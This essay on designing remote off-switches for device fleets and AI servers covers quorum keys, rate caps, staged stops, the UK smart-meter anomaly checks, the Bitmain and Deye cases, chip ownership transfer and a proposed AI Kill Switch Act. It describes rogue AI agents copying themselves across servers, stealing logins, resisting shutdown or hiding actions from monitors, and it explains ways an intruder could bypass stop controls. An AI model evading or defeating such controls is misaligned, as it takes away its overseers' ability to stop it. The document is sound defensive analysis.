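An operator could apply the regulator's cap to commands that stop devices as well as to takeovers. Suppose a fleet has one million devices and the operator allows 5,000 stops a day. A thief with one day's access could stop at most 0.5% of the fleet, but the operator would need 200 days to stop all of it in a real emergency.

| Stops allowed per day | Thief with one day's access | Thief with ten days' access | Genuine stop of the whole fleet |
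|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 days |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 200 days |
| 50,000 | 5% | 50% | 20 days |
| 500,000 | 50% | 100% | 2 days |

Raising the cap tenfold lets the operator stop the fleet ten times as fast, but it also lets a thief stop ten times as many devices in a day. No setting of the cap protects against a thief and still lets the operator stop the whole fleet within an hour. The operator therefore needs a separate emergency command that has no cap but requires more people to sign it. For example, one employee might sign ordinary stops, while the emergency command needs signatures from five of seven key holders.

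A separate machine could count the stop commands and add a second signature to each one until the count reaches the limit, and the devices would reject any command without that signature. The console shouldn't do the counting because an intruder who controls it could reset the count, and the devices can't do it because each one receives only its own commands. The machine should count over the previous 24 hours, not by calendar day. Otherwise an intruder could send 5,000 commands just before midnight and another 5,000 just after.

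A cap can also block a necessary stop. A thief could use up the day's allowance on idle machines, leaving the operator unable to stop the one that needs stopping. The operator can prevent this by reserving part of the allowance for a second key, stored elsewhere, and by letting the emergency command stop a single machine as well as the whole fleet.

### What Britain built

In Britain's finished system, a critical command needs both the supplier's signature and the central hub's authentication code. Disconnection is presumably a critical command, since few commands could do more harm. A thief with a supplier's stolen key would therefore still have to get each critical command past the DCC, the company that runs the hub.

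The DCC looks for unusual numbers of commands. Each supplier sets a limit for every type of critical command, and the DCC sets another for all suppliers together, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008*, a proposal to amend the industry's rules. If six suppliers each allowed 1,000 disconnections a day and the DCC allowed 3,000 in total, an attacker who had captured all six could send only 3,000 a day instead of 6,000.

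The DCC holds commands that exceed a limit and alerts the supplier. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, which allow no exceptions, the supplier can download the held commands for 120 hours while it investigates. It then returns a signed list that marks each command "release" or "delete", and the DCC acts on the list within 24 hours. The DCC archives any commands still held after 120 hours and deletes them 30 days later.

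Genuine commands can also be blocked. In 2017 the DCC told suppliers about blocked commands by email, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017), so a supplier that missed the email might not have realised its commands never reached the meters. The DCC now also sends an alert through the system for each blocked command. Waiting a day to disconnect a customer who hasn't paid does little harm, but an AI operator couldn't wait that long to stop an attack.

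To raise a limit, a supplier submits a signed file, which the DCC processes within 72 hours, or within 24 if the supplier justifies the urgency. If the new limit doesn't fit the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior officer at the supplier, using contact details it already has. This call could expose a thief who had stolen the keys for signing both these files and commands. However, suppliers also use the same kind of file-signing key to release blocked commands, and the procedure doesn't require a call before they do. A thief with both keys might therefore get past the supplier's own limit within a day, although the DCC investigates separately when commands exceed its system-wide limit.

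The level of each limit matters as much as the procedure. Before June 2023, a supplier that forgot to set a limit for a critical command could send that command any number of times. Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023) changed the default to zero, so a forgotten limit now blocks the command. A sample file in the same guidelines allows 999,999 requests of one type in 24 hours. The figure only illustrates the format, but a real limit that high would barely restrain an attacker.

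The DCC can also block a command that contains an unusually high or low value, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*. That might catch an attacker who raised the price of electricity to exhaust people's credit, if the DCC had set a limit on that value.

None of these checks would catch shutdown code built into the meter. In *When Smart Meters get Hacked*, Hunn warns that a programmer at the manufacturer could add code to disconnect the supply. In ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, he says such code could turn off every meter on a particular date a year later. The meters would need no command, so the DCC would have no commands to count. Inspecting the software before installation and using meters from several makers both offer some protection.

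Accounts differ on how early Britain took smart meter security seriously. *UK govt warned of smart meter risks in 2012* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) relays a Financial Times report that every meter used the same encryption key and that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had intervened. Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted Because GCHQ Designed* (2016) reports that the government told Parliament it had worked with GCHQ since the "very early design stage". Both accounts could be true if the shared key appeared in an early design. In the published specification, each meter has its own secret.

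### Staged stops and separate keys

Britain's limits suit a business that has little reason to disconnect many homes on the same day. An AI operator may restart thousands of servers in a day to install an update, so a daily cap high enough to allow this would also let a thief stop thousands. The operator could instead limit how many servers can be off at the same time. With a limit of 2%, it could update a fleet of 10,000 in 50 batches of 200, and a thief could keep only 200 off at once. Losing those 200 could still interrupt a training run that depends on all the servers, but most users of a service spread across the fleet would notice little.

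For a larger stop, the operator could shut down the fleet in stages. Suppose a command stops 100 of the 10,000 servers immediately, another 900 after ten minutes and the remaining 9,000 after ten more. A genuine stop then takes 20 minutes. If the command is false and staff cancel it within ten minutes, the thief has stopped only 1% of the fleet.

In the first stage, the operator should stop the servers it suspects most. If an agent is already copying itself from one server to another, 20 minutes is too long, so the larger quorum should be able to skip the pauses. A thief might also cancel a genuine stop after its first stage. A cancellation could therefore expire after, say, 30 minutes unless the larger quorum extends it.

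Giving each site its own stop key limits the damage if a thief gets around these controls. If the 10,000 servers are divided equally among ten sites, a thief with one key can stop at most 1,000. This works only if the keys are stored separately, because an intruder who controlled a console with access to all ten could stop the whole fleet. Each site also needs its own backup key.

Using different equipment at different sites may help too. Anderson and Fuloria noted that three makes of meter and six suppliers' software would produce 18 combinations, and that this variety might limit the spread of an error or attack. An AI operator with two kinds of BMC firmware would have twice as many versions to patch, but if one had a flaw, the half of its fleet using the other might keep running.

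### Stops that can be undone

Fourteen days' notice is too long for an emergency stop, but it would work well for commands that do permanent harm, because few people need to replace a key or erase a disk within minutes. A BMC could wait seven days before accepting a new key, keep accepting the old one in the meantime, and notify every key holder of the change. If an attacker tried to lock the operator out, as in the meter scenario, the operator would have a week to cancel the change with the backup key.

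The operator can't wait a week to replace a stolen key, so the backup key should allow immediate replacement. A thief who got the backup key could also replace keys immediately, so it should stay offline and require a quorum to use.

A storage system can apply a similar delay to erasure. When somebody orders it to delete a saved model, it could hide the files from users but keep them for 30 days. After an attack like the one on Stryker, the operator could restore the files instead of rebuilding them. The delay would also preserve evidence after a genuine stop. To destroy a dangerous model immediately, a company would need a way to skip the delay, with approval from the larger quorum.

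The operator shouldn't depend on a program to save its work when a stop command arrives, because a compromised program could use the extra time to copy itself or delete its records. With regular saves to storage that the program can't overwrite, the operator can cut the power immediately.

### A safe resting state for robots and vehicles

Most servers can safely lose power at any moment, but a moving machine needs somewhere safe to stop. A drone should land, and a car should leave the traffic lane. The designer has to choose this resting state in advance and store it where no remote command can change it. Otherwise an attacker who captured the switch could order every car to brake on a motorway.

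Suppose a company runs 2,000 driverless taxis in one city. If the stop command makes them halt wherever they are, anyone who captures the switch could block streets across the city, including those that ambulances need. If the command instead makes them refuse new passengers, drive to the nearest parking space and shut down, an attacker could still leave the city short of taxis, but most roads would stay open.

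The gentler stop works only if the company can still trust the driving software. If the company needs to stop that software itself, a separate, simpler controller has to stop the car, perhaps in its lane with the hazard lights on. Stopping this way is more dangerous, so the company should require more approvals before it sends the command to many cars at once.

People nearby may also need to move a stopped car, for instance to let a fire engine through. An override that restored full control would help car thieves, so the designer could copy the meter's red button and let anyone inside drive the car 200 metres at walking pace, which is enough to clear a road but not to steal the car.

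### Restarting without letting the thief back in

After a false stop, a thief who still has the key could stop the servers again, so staff should use the backup key to make the BMCs reject the stolen one before restarting any servers. They can do this while the servers are off, because BMCs run on standby power. They should then check the firmware using attestation, and restart a few servers before the rest.

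A restart also needs its own signed command and key. If the stop key could restart servers, a thief who stole it after a genuine stop could switch a dangerous system back on.

It is harder to decide how many people should approve a restart. Each extra approval further delays a hospital's service after a false stop, but a hasty restart after a genuine one may release the agent that the operator has just stopped. In the first few minutes, staff may not know whether the stop was genuine.

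A limited restart would help in both cases. Two key holders might be able to run 1% of the servers for one hour, with access only to the hospital's systems. Restarting the rest, or restoring full network access, would need a third holder. Like the meter's reserve, this would keep the essential service running briefly while the operator investigates, and limit the harm from a mistaken restart.

The restart should be gradual for electrical reasons too. Hunn argues in *Squirrels, Grid Security and a Stuffed Rudd* that switching a million meters back on at once could damage the grid more than switching them off, because nobody would know how much electricity the homes were about to use. An AI operator can predict its demand better, but 10,000 servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would still add 100 megawatts at once. If the operator started 500 servers every five minutes, demand would rise by 5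 megawatts at a time, and the last group would start after 95 minutes.

The restart system must not depend on the servers that are off. If the login service or the key holders' phone numbers are on the stopped cluster, staff may be unable to authorise a restart. The electricity industry has a similar problem after a large blackout, when some power stations must start without electricity from the grid, which engineers call a black start.

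Badly designed rules can discourage companies from keeping this equipment. US regulators classed power stations capable of a black start as critical and threatened their owners with heavy fines for not securing them. Anderson and Fuloria report that owners of coal-fired stations responded by getting rid of the diesel generators they used for black starts. Their stations no longer counted as critical, but the grid became harder to restart.

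## Who may press the switch when owner and operator differ?

Bitcoin miners often keep their machines in other companies' buildings, where electricity is cheap. According to Bitmain, the Chinese company that made the machines, a host in Shenyang, China, refused to return about 1,000 of them to their owner in 2014, and a host in Georgia kept about 2,000 in 2015. Bitmain began building a remote off-switch so that owners could stop machines their hosts refused to return. In April 2017 an anonymous critic revealed that the unfinished switch was already in every model Bitmain was selling, and that the owners had no control over it.

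### Bitmain's unfinished switch

Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else’s)* describes how the switch worked. Each of Bitmain's Antminer machines contacted an internet address that Bitmain owned when it went online and every one to 11 minutes afterward, and was set up to send its serial number and network details. The machine kept mining if the server replied "true" and stopped if it replied "false". The person who found the code confirmed this on a real machine.

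The machine didn't check who had sent the reply. An internet provider, or a hacker who redirected Bitmain's address, could have answered "false" to every Antminer that checked in and stopped them all within about 11 minutes. Brave New Coin's *Antbleed exposes ‘70 percent’ of Bitcoin miners to attack* quotes an estimate from antbleed.com, a website set up by the critics, that the switch could stop up to 70% of all mining equipment. Bitcoin Magazine's source inferred a share of at least half from Bitmain's lead in the market, but said it was difficult to be certain. The Bitcoin network normally confirms a batch of payments about every ten minutes. Losing 70% of its capacity would have increased that to about 33 minutes until the system adjusted.

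No report describes anyone using the switch against a customer. Bitmain says it shut down its test server in December 2016, and the address did not lead to a working server when Bitcoin Magazine published its article. IBTimes UK wrote that the server usually replied "true", but the server was apparently already offline by then.

Bitmain first told Bitcoin Magazine that the feature let owners control their machines and gave Bitmain no control over machines it didn't own. It later said that it had never finished the feature and called leaving the code in the firmware a bug. The later account is easier to believe, because nothing in the published exchange between machine and server identified the machine's owner or asked for the owner's permission. Whoever ran the server would have decided which machines to stop.

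Peter Todd, a developer of Bitcoin's main software, thought incompetence was the kindest explanation. He also suspected the switch might have been a last resort for shutting down competitors. Bitmain ran its own mining farms, so it competed with its customers, but nobody has shown that it planned to use the switch against them. If the customers had held their own key, they wouldn't have had to guess Bitmain's motives.

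### What an owner's switch would have needed

Bitmain's switch would also have failed against a dishonest host. The machines kept running when no server answered, so a host could defeat the switch just by blocking the server's address. Bitmain published a command that did this, as a temporary fix for worried customers.

Bitmain promised that a future version of the switch would be off by default and would let customers run their own servers. That would have taken the decision away from Bitmain, but a host could have blocked a customer's server as easily as Bitmain's.

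To keep control, the owner would have to install its own public key in each machine before sending the machine to the host. The machine would accept only replies that carried the owner's signature and a fresh nonce, and it would have to stop when it received no valid reply. The switch would then work as an operating licence, and the host couldn't keep the machine running by blocking messages.

The machine would also have to reject any firmware that left out this check. Antminers seem to have lacked that protection, because Brave New Coin reports that the critics had written a patch that removed the switch. A dishonest host could have installed a similar patch.

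Even this design wouldn't bring the machines back. It would end the host's income from running them, which would give the host a reason to negotiate, but the host could still sell them for parts. The design would also help an owner who was in the wrong, because a machine can't detect whether the host has a legal right to hold it. Bitmain doesn't explain why the hosts kept the machines. If an owner hadn't paid for electricity, the host may have had a legal right to hold them until the owner paid.

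### Dividing the rights

The table shows a proposed division of rights for equipment that several parties share. The operator is the company that houses and runs the machine, and the tenant is the customer who rents it.

| Right | Owner | Operator | Vendor | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any machine it owns | Any machine in its building | Only for a dangerous defect, and only if the owner agreed in advance | Its own jobs, and any server it rents alone |
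| Resume | Can lift its own stop, and the vendor's after an inspection | Can lift its own stop | Can lift its own stop | Can lift its own stop |
| Veto | New firmware, new keys and transfers of ownership | Restarts that would endanger the building | Firmware it hasn't signed | Planned stops, until the agreed notice has run out |
| Be notified | Of every stop, immediately | Of every stop, immediately | Of stops that its product caused | Before a planned stop, and immediately after an urgent one |
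| See the log | Every entry about its machines, without tenants' private data | Every entry about machines in its building, without tenants' private data | Entries about its firmware | Entries that affected its work |

Nobody can veto an urgent stop. A veto would help a tenant who thought the operator was overreacting, but a rogue AI agent that had stolen the tenant's login could also use it.

A stopped machine restarts only when every party that stopped it has lifted its own stop. Factories use the same rule during repairs, when each technician puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch and nobody can turn it on until all the padlocks are off. The rule prevents one party from restarting a server that another still considers dangerous. But a party that goes bankrupt or loses its key could keep a machine off forever. A tenant's stop should therefore lapse when its lease ends, and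 the contract should name somebody who can lift an abandoned stop.

A cryptographic key can't keep a machine running, because whoever controls the building can always cut its power. An owner or tenant can therefore only use a contract to restrain the operator from stopping a machine. The owner can use a key to block a restart, though, because a machine that needs the owner's signature to start will stay off whatever the operator does.

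### Rented AI servers

An investment fund might own 1,000 servers, a hosting company might run them, and an AI company might rent 200. The hosting company sees one of the rented servers attacking a hospital's network and calls the AI company, where an engineer says the attack is an authorised security test.

Under the table's rules, the hosting company can stop the server immediately, and the AI company can't restart it until the hosting company agrees. Stopping the server protects the hospital if the engineer was wrong or was really an intruder. If the engineer was right, the AI company loses some computing time, and its contract determines who pays.

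The AI company can also stop any server of which it is the only renter, without waiting for the hosting company to respond. This reduces the risk of a missed stop when it discovers the problem first. Its extra key adds little danger, because a thief who steals the key can stop only the servers that the AI company is renting. On a server that several customers share, the AI company should be able to stop only its own jobs.

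If the AI company pays late, the hosting company could instead send a planned stop, and the server's BMC would wait out the notice period in the contract, perhaps 14 days, before cutting the power. The hosting company could skip the notice period by falsely labelling the stop as urgent. But if every stop command has to include a signed reason, the hosting company would have to sign a false statement that the AI company could later show to a court.

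### A leased robot

A warehouse might lease a crate-lifting robot from a finance company. The warehouse then operates the robot, and the finance company owns it. Anyone standing near the robot should be able to press its emergency button, whatever the lease says.

If the warehouse misses its payments, the finance company may want to disable the robot. A debt never justifies the risk of a dropped load, so the finance company's key should let the robot put down its load and return to its charger, and only then prevent it from starting its next shift.

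The manufacturer has its strongest case for a stop key when a defect could injure someone. It may learn from an accident elsewhere that the same model sometimes fails to detect people, and calling every customer could take days. The finance company and the warehouse could agree in the lease that the manufacturer may order a controlled stop for such a defect if two of the manufacturer's employees sign the order. A technician would inspect the robot before the finance company lifted the stop.

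### Employees' laptops and phones

When a company owns the laptop an employee uses, the company is both owner and operator, and the employee is like a tenant. The company can lock or erase the laptop, but it should tell the employee and let them see why.

An employee's personal phone reverses these roles. The employee owns and operates the phone, and the company only has its email and work apps on it. The company should therefore be able to stop or erase those apps and nothing else. Stryker's management system could do more than that.

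### Separate keys for separate roles

A device can enforce much of the table through the list of permitted commands it stores for each key. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, already divides the owner's own powers this way. It has one key for the owner, another for unlocking the chip so that ownership can change, and others for the owner's software. A thief who stole only a software key could sign programs for the chip but couldn't transfer it to a new owner.

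For an off-switch, the owner's main key could sign certificates for the other parties. The hosting company's certificate would expire with the hosting contract, and the tenant's with the lease, so nobody would have to remember to remove them. If the owner and the hosting company had a dispute, the owner could revoke the company's certificate early.

Separate keys are useful only if separate parties hold them. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes ownership in Caliptra, an open design for a security component that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips. The design lets a manufacturer use one key pair as the owner's key, the debugging key and the vendor's recovery key. CHIPS Alliance doesn't recommend this, but a buyer should ask whether the manufacturer has done it, because whoever held that key pair would have all three roles.

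### Firmware that vendor and owner both sign

Separate stop keys won't restrain a vendor that can install new firmware at will. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* addresses this by requiring two signatures of equal weight. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner wants it installed. The specification covers processors, AI chips and network cards, and version 2.0 added other parts, including baseboard management controllers.

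Requiring two signatures gives each party a veto. The vendor needs the owner's approval to add a shutdown function, and the owner needs the vendor's approval to remove a safety check. The owner can't bypass the vendor by substituting another key, because the chip compares the vendor's key with a fingerprint in its fuses and won't start if they don't match.

The owner's signature is less useful if the owner can't tell what the firmware does. Published source code makes inspection possible, but somebody still has to read it. Bitmain's code was public, yet Antbleed was exposed only about nine months after it was added in July 2016. An owner with thousands of servers could pay an independent laboratory to inspect each update before signing it. That would delay urgent security patches, so the owner might sign those after a shorter review.

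Caliptra's two signatures protect firmware, not individual stop commands. But the firmware determines which commands a BMC will accept, so an owner with no control over the firmware can't rely on any list of rights stored in it.

### Selling, renting and repairing a server

A chip cannot verify who legally owns it. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* explains that a party establishes ownership of a device by installing its own signature-checking key. The vendor is the first owner in this sense, because it installs a key before selling the device. If the buyer never replaces that key or adds another, the buyer has legal title while the vendor keeps technical control.

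In a proposal for the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre equipment, Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA describe a standard way to transfer control of a chip. A new chip trusts only the vendor's keys. The buyer installs a firmware key, which the chip loses when powered off unless the buyer then installs a locking key. To sell the chip, the owner requests a random challenge from it and signs the response with the private half of the locking key. The chip then erases the locking key and, after losing power, returns to its original state.

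Caliptra uses fuses to stop an earlier owner from reclaiming the chip. The chip keeps the owner's keys in ordinary memory, sealed with a code that depends on a secret inside the chip and on the number of fuses burned so far. It burns one fuse when an owner locks it and another when the owner unlocks it. If a seller saved the old keys and their code and copied them back after the sale, the code would no longer match the number of burned fuses.

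The number of fuses in a chip limits how many times it can change hands. Under CHIPS Alliance's rule, each locking or unlocking uses one fuse, so 128 fuses allow 64 complete cycles, although the organization's worked example gives about 128. Even 64 cycles would be more than enough for a server that changes owners two or three times, but not enough for one whose operator locked and unlocked it for every short rental.

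While a chip is unlocked between owners, anyone who can send it commands can claim it. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk because companies that handle huge numbers of devices would find it difficult to get authorisation for every transfer. They rely on attestation to reveal whether the wrong party has installed a key. A company should therefore lock its servers before sending them to a host it doesn't trust.

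OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* is stricter and requires the chip's maker or current owner to endorse the new owner's keys. This prevents a thief from claiming the chip in transit, but an honest buyer may have trouble if the seller has gone bankrupt and the maker won't help. A maker could also refuse its endorsement to control where its products are resold.

Besides the chip's keys, a seller has to remove any stop keys in the server's BMC, any accounts on a management console and any operating licence that the old owner renews. If any of these remain, the previous owner may still be able to stop the server. The buyer should also set the minimum firmware version again. Under Hillier and Zhang's proposal, the minimum version returns to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes, which might let an intruder install an old version with a known flaw.

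Hillier and Zhang suggest that the tenant of a rented machine could hold the firmware key while the owner keeps the locking key. The tenant would know that nobody had changed the firmware without its agreement, and the owner could take the machine back at the end of the lease. However, an owner may want sole control over some of the firmware, such as a remote off-switch. Hillier and Zhang say this would require a third layer of signatures, which their current version doesn't cover. Until a later version does, the owner should keep the off-switch on a separate device, such as a BMC, for which the tenant holds no firmware key.

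Repairs give a dishonest host another way to bypass the owner. If an owner loses its locking key, or a fault damages the record of its keys, the vendor can use a recovery key to reset the chip. A host could deliberately damage the record, then tell the vendor that it owned the server and had lost the key. If the vendor reset the chip, the host would gain control of the server. The vendor has to check its sales records and contact the registered owner before it resets the chip.

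Hillier and Zhang would let vendors offer owners the option to turn off this recovery key. An owner who did so would be safe from a careless or dishonest vendor, but could be left with an unusable chip if it lost its own key. The owner of one server should probably keep the vendor's recovery key, while a large company with several backups of its own key could do without it.

In CHIPS Alliance's example, the server's BMC holds the vendor's private recovery key and signs the chip's challenge. If a vendor built its products this way, an intruder who took over one BMC might be able to steal a key that can reset every chip that trusts it. The vendor should keep the key in its own HSM and use the BMC only to pass messages.

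### Deye: a vendor disables its customers' equipment

In November 2024, some owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that the devices had stopped working. An inverter turns the current from solar panels or batteries into the kind that household appliances use, so a home without a grid connection has no electricity if its inverter fails. The screen displayed a message that the inverter was not permitted in the owner's country, with details of whom to contact.

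BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a blog post based partly on other websites, dates the shutdown to 15 November and links it to a commercial dispute. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that Deye makes for it and has reportedly had exclusive rights to the US market since 2018. Other companies were selling Deye-branded inverters there, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce its rights. The shutdown affected Deye-branded inverters but not Sol-Ark's.

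Deye denied that it had controlled the inverters remotely. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that the inverters regularly check their own authorisation and had displayed the message automatically. Utility Dive, relaying a Reuters report, describes the inverters as disabled from China. The difference may matter little to an owner left without electricity, because the manufacturer also writes the rules that an automatic check follows.

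The accounts also disagree about the scale, and no reliable count exists. Deye said only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all in the United States, but BornCity cites reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. An unverified reader comment on the BornCity post describes 16 days without power or running water in Costa Rica before Deye supplied a code.

Deye's best argument was safety. It said the inverters lacked UL certification, an American safety standard, and that using them against the rules could be dangerous. That would justify a warning, and perhaps a shutdown if a particular fault was likely to start a fire. But the messages also mentioned exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters and so had an interest in the dispute. An exclusivity agreement has nothing to do with safety. Deye also relied on its contracts with distributors,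 which the homeowners hadn't signed.

Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households replacement inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. The homeowners therefore faced buying another inverter because the companies disagreed over who could sell to them.

The table's rules would have forbidden this shutdown unless Deye could point to a dangerous defect and the owner had agreed in advance. Requiring two signatures would have let an owner refuse an update that added the authorisation check, but the check may already have been in the firmware when the owner bought the inverter. A company buying AI servers should ask before it pays whether they contain any remote stop or licence check. Its contract should forbid the vendor from using either in a commercial dispute, including one with a third party.

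An earlier problem with Deye's inverters in Germany shows why an owner's veto can't be absolute. Some models lacked a relay that the German standard required. Deye offered a free external one, but some owners declined it and blocked the company's update servers. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, the updates then apparently arrived from other addresses, and inverters without the relay stopped supplying power.

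Deye had overridden the owners' clear refusal. But the owners had also refused a protective relay that the standard required, so Deye had a much better case than in the United States. If the update had required an owner's signature, it would have failed, and the inverters would have kept running without the relay. Somebody outside the dispute, such as the local grid company or a court, would then have had to decide whether the owners could keep running them that way.

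### A log that nobody can quietly change

After a disputed stop, each party needs to know who ordered it. If only the operator keeps the log, the operator can delete an entry that counts against it. CHIPS Alliance advises operators to audit every ownership command and to raise an alert when a chip enters recovery mode. The same advice makes sense for stops, restarts and changes of key.

The device could sign each log entry and include a hash of the previous one. A hash changes if anyone alters the data used to compute it. If the operator removed entry 50 from a log of 100, the hash in entry 51 would no longer match the entry before it. The owner and tenant should each receive new entries immediately, because an operator with the only copy could delete the last ten without leaving a gap.

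An operator could also fail to send the latest entries. To reveal this, the device could send every party a signed message each hour with the number of the last entry. If the message gave 100 as the last entry, a tenant whose copy ended at 94 would know that entries 95 to 100 were missing. If the hourly message didn't arrive, the tenant would call the operator.

Some entries may contain information about other customers, so the device could give a tenant the full text of the entries about that tenant and only the hashes of the rest. If a court later ordered the operator to disclose a hidden entry, the tenant could compute its hash and confirm that the operator hadn't changed it. The device should mix a random number into each entry before hashing it, or a tenant could guess the entry's contents and test the guess against the hash.

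### What keys can settle

Each party has a good claim to some control. The owner paid for the machine and loses most if a host refuses to return it. The operator is responsible for the safety of the building and its other customers, and will probably be the first to see smoke. The vendor may be the only party that knows of a defect about to injure someone. The tenant's customers depend on its service, and the tenant often has no part in the dispute that stops that service.

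| Dispute | What keys can do | What a contract or court must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A host won't return an owner's servers | Keep the servers from running and stop the host from claiming them | Whether the owner owes the host money, and who gets the servers |
| A vendor wants to disable equipment sold without its permission | Block an update that the owner hasn't signed | Whether the sale broke a contract, and who compensates the buyer |
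| An operator stops a tenant's server | Prove who gave the order, when, and for what stated reason | Whether the reason was good enough, and who pays for the lost work |
| Two companies both claim to have bought a server | Keep it locked to whoever installed the current key | Which company has legal title |
| A tenant wants an operator to keep a server on | Very little, because the operator can unplug it | How much notice the operator must give |

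The parties can prepare for these disputes by giving an independent arbitrator a key. A server in dispute would restart, or pass to a new owner, only with signatures from two of the three: the owner, the operator and the arbitrator. If the owner and operator disagreed, the arbitrator would hear both sides and sign with one of them. Urgent stops would still need only one signature, because an arbitrator might take weeks to decide.

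The arrangement would have given the miners' owners more than Bitmain's switch could. A host with a genuine claim for unpaid electricity could have proved it to the arbitrator and got permission to run or sell the machines, while a host that had simply taken them would have been left with equipment that didn't work. The owner would still have needed a court, and perhaps the police, to recover the machines.

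## Should governments be able to trigger the switch?

Politicians use "kill switch" for two powers. One is the power to shut off AI chips through a built-in switch, whether or not their owner agrees. The other is the power to legally order an AI company to stop its own system. Someone who steals the key to a chip switch can stop the chips directly, while someone who forges a legal order still has to fool the company that receives it.

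### A switch in the chip

Supporters of a chip switch mostly want to stop people who would ignore a legal order. A smuggler won't obey a regulator, but smuggled AI chips would stop working if they needed licences and nobody renewed them. The switch could also help enforce a treaty, because a court in one country can't order a data centre in another to shut down.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) says that the company's chips have no kill switch and that building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It calls a built-in switch a single point of failure and notes that NVIDIA's GPUs run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres.

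Suppose one key can stop every chip a company has sold, and thieves have a 0.1% chance of stealing it each year. Over ten years, the chance of a theft is about 1%, and the thief could then stop the chips in every hospital and data centre that uses them. Now suppose that 20 AI companies each guard their own switch, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a year. The chance that at least one company loses its switch is about 18% a year, much higher than 0.1%, but a government can plan for the loss of one AI company more easily than for the loss of every chip.

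Designers could reduce this danger. Petrie proposes giving different batches of chips different keys and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key. The CNAS proposal covers only high-performance data-centre AI chips, so it would leave out most of the scanners and all the game consoles on NVIDIA's list. These measures would make theft harder and less damaging, but a switch that can stop thousands of AI servers would still attract capable attackers.

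NVIDIA's example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt people's communications while leaving the government a way to read them. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the government's access made users trust the system less. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A chip switch could fail in the same way if smugglers found a way around it and honest owners were left with the risk of a false stop.

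Some of NVIDIA's other arguments are weaker. It says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, but Petrie has published his design, and buyers would know that their chips needed licences. NVIDIA also accepts remote wipe on phones because the feature is optional and the user controls it, but the attack on Stryker shows that attackers can take over an optional feature too. A user-controlled switch would also be useless against smugglers, since they would control it.

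NVIDIA compares an off-switch in a chip to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps. An honest buyer would object to that. Security engineering can't settle whether governments should limit owners' control to catch dishonest owners. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose such a switch, since a chip that somebody else can turn off is less attractive to customers.

Foreign customers have the most reason to worry. On 31 July 2025, a few days before NVIDIA published its statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator mentioned American politicians' calls for tracking features. It published no proof of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that one existed, but the suspicion had still become a problem for sales.

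A treaty would face the same distrust. If China and the United States both had to sign every licence, either could stop all the chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each country would license its own chips and the switch would restrain neither. Adding a neutral third party might solve this if each licence needed signatures from two of the three parties. A country that suspected cheating would then have to persuade the third party to refuse as well. Both countries would also need to inspect the chips, because neither would trust a switch that the other had built.

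As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not a remote off-switch. A location check could reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but officials would still have to find the holder or persuade another government to act. The bill therefore avoids NVIDIA's main objection, that an attacker could stop chips remotely, as long as nobody later makes the chip's operation depend on the location check.

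No working prototype of a licence enforced inside the chip is publicly known, so a government couldn't require one soon. It could much sooner order companies to use the controls they already have.

### An order to the company

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It is aimed at developers of the most powerful systems, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

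Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out a shutdown order itself and that Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. An intruder in the department's computers therefore couldn't turn off a model from there, so NVIDIA's warning about hackers applies much less to this bill than to a switch built into chips.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that released its first large model in March 2027 would have earned nothing from it in 2026, so the bill might not apply until 2028. Homeland Security could close that gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every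 year after that.

The revenue test also leaves out criminals with stolen copies and small firms that run somebody else's powerful model on rented machines, like the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example. The bill can make a large company stop the copies it runs, but it gives Homeland Security no way to stop the rest.

### What would justify an order

The secretary could issue an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The clearest trigger is unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials can check these numbers, but by the time an incident reaches either threshold, much of the harm has happened.

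Other triggers require no deaths or financial losses. They include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring tool, and a loss of control. The bill defines a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and gives examples such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

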